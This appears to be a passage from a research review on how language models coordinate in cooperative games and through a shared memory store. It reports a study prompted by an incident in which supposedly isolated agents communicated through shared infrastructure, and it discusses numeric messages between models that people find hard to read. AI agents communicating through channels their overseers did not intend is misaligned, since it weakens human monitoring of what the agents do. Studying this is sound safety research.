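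These questions are easier than Cat and Dog because neither player has private information. Both see the same list and can match by choosing anything that stands out to both of them. In Cat and Dog, the players have to agree on how to pair two positions of a light with two animals. "On" may be the more noticeable position, but that doesn't settle which animal it goes with. The penalty for a mistake is also larger in Cat and Dog, where a wrong guess about the animal loses 10 and there is a safe option worth 5, while a mismatch on the questionnaire scores nothing.

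Models also do well when a hint resembles the thing it stands for. Hayler and colleagues tested this with Hint-Guess, a game in which one player knows which of a partner's cards is the target and must show one of their own cards as a hint. Each card has two features, such as a colour and a shape. Suppose both players can see all the cards, and Ben holds a blue square and a red circle, with the circle as the target. Ann holds a blue square and a green triangle. If she shows the triangle, Ben can work out that she means the circle, because she would have used her blue square to point to his. In every case of this kind, four models gave the hint a person would give. In the hardest cases, which combined this reasoning with partial resemblance, they did so 94 per cent of the time.

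### Hanabi without training

In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 language models on the full game, in teams of two to five copies of the same model. Models that reason at length before answering generally scored more than 13 points out of 25, and the others fewer than 10. The best averaged 15 to 18 when the prompt also gave strategic advice and listed what each player could deduce from earlier hints. Experienced human players score about 18 to 23.

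Part of the difficulty was keeping track of the game. When four of the best models, all from 2025, had to record their own deductions from turn to turn, their scores fell by 1.2 points (o3) to about 3.7 points (o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Hayler and colleagues also point out that the scoring was lenient, because teams kept their points after losing all their lives.

Mixed teams did not collapse as self-play agents had. When the models kept their own records, teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3 points and teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9. Replacing one o4-mini with a Grok 3 Mini raised the team's score by about 1.7 points. The mixed teams may have avoided a collapse only because the models had no private code to lose. Level 1 off-belief agents, which used only the literal content of hints, had scored higher than these teams in two-player games.

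In a smaller version of Hanabi with three colours, three ranks and a maximum score of 9, Hayler and colleagues found that most of the language models' failures came from mismatched assumptions. Often the player receiving a hint relied on the Good Touch Principle, a convention among human players that the team will play every hinted card, but the partner had not followed it when giving the hint. All the models scored well below the 7.7 points that agents trained with a large entropy bonus achieve, and the written principles did not raise their scores.

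### A store that nobody described as shared

In all of these games, each model's instructions include the fact that it has a partner. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) left this out of the instructions in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated through shared infrastructure, and this incident prompted the study.

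The experiment concerns traces, the lasting effects that one agent's actions leave for others to find, such as the state of the prisoners' light bulb. Coordination through such traces in a shared medium is called stigmergy, an idea that began with studies of how termites build nests.

Four copies of a model each receive a short arithmetic task and a store where they can save values under names of their choice. The prompt presents the store as part of the agent's own workspace and mentions no other agents. Two of the agents hold halves of one calculation. In one run, an agent had to find C_B, the sum of the digits of 861298, and report C_A times C_B. Another had the same final task but received the number for C_A, 659838. Neither could finish alone. (In other runs, the agents had to add the two halves.) Two further agents had complete tasks of their own. With GPT-6 Astra, the run went like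 this:

1. Both agents listed the names in the store and found it empty.
2. One saved 34 as "C_B" and the other saved 39 as "C_A".
3. Both listed the names again and saw the new entries.
4. Each read the missing half, and both submitted 1326.

To check that the shared store made this possible, Abrahamsson and colleagues gave each agent a private store without changing the instructions. In another condition, they kept the store shared but removed the clause "check your workspace again before submitting" from the prompt. They ran each condition 50 times in the original program and 50 times in one that a second researcher had rebuilt from a written description. The table gives the results for GPT-6 Astra in that order.

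| Condition | Runs in which an agent read another's entry | Runs in which both halves' holders were right |
|---|---|---|
| Shared store | 50 and 50 | 49 and 47 |
| Private stores | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Shared store, clause removed | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |

The clause worked mainly by changing when agents looked in the store. Every agent looked at the start, when the store was empty. With the clause, 99 and 97 of the 100 agents holding a half looked again after their partner had saved something, compared with none without it. Without the clause, GPT-6 Astra also saved results in only 28 and 23 runs, instead of all 50.

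In the original program, agents running GPT-5.4 read one another's entries in all 50 runs, while agents running Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in none of 100. The Gemini agents had never saved their halves, so there was nothing to find. When the researchers put the missing halves in the store beforehand, Gemini 3.7 Flash used them and succeeded in all 50 runs of both programs.

The wording may matter beyond that one clause. When the second researcher wrote new tasks and instructions, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in only 13 of 50 runs. But the model also ran at a lower reasoning setting, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

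### Using a note and writing one for somebody

Success disappeared when the stores were private and agents could no longer reach what others had left, which shows that they had been using it. This does not show that any agent wrote in order to inform others. An agent may save a result for its own later use, as Kate does with her medicine bottle, and another may happen to find it. The entry is then a cue, since the agent would have saved it anyway.

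Abrahamsson and colleagues favour this reading. With the clause in place, GPT-6 Astra's agents saved their halves in every run, whether the store was shared or private. Without it, they did so in 28 and 23 runs with a shared store and in 27 and 20 with private ones. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the instructions were identical for shared and private stores, so an agent saving its half for others to read would have done so just as often in a private store.

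The agents' recorded reasoning is more informative. Before saving 34, the agent in the example wrote that C_A had not been supplied, so it would save the intermediate result it knew. Of the 381 agents in the main experiment that held a half and read another agent's entry, only 21 mentioned another worker, process or person, and none of those 21 ran GPT-6 Astra. In the follow-up with private and shared stores, none of the 1,600 agents holding a half mentioned one. A direct test would be to tell some agents that others can read the store, tell the rest that nobody can, and compare what the two groups save.

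An agent can also read an entry without using it, so a simple count of reads can overstate coordination. In the same run, the two agents with complete tasks both saved a result as "eighth_term", and the later entry replaced the earlier one. One agent read back 77, recognised that it was wrong for its own task and submitted 52.

### Why the store needs no codebook

The agents could find each other's halves because both tasks used the names "C_A" and "C_B". In the main experiment's original program, 396 of the 615 reads of another agent's entry used names that came from the task text. The value, 39, was the number the partner had to multiply by, so it needed no interpretation. A researcher with the two tasks and a record of the store can follow the exchange without studying the agents' habits.

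A light bulb has no label, so Bob needs to know Alice's rule for what on and off mean. If Alice could save "animal: cat" in a store that Bob could read, they would need no convention beyond English. The models had already learned English from text, and the people reading their logs knew it too.

Messages made of ordinary symbols can still be hard to read. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026), models sent each other lists of numbers with no assigned meaning before choosing whether to cooperate. All four models often reused values from the table of rewards. In one-round games, the receivers' choices depended on the numbers their partners had written, but not on random numbers inserted by a program. Even so, the messages were hard for people to interpret. A 5 might refer to a reward of 5, but nothing indicates whether the sender is proposing that reward,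 expecting it or just repeating it.

Agents using the store began with a shared vocabulary, because whoever wrote the tasks had given each half the same name in both. If one task had called the missing half "C_A" and the other had used a different name, the agent reading the store would have had to guess which entry it needed. Abrahamsson and colleagues did not test this.
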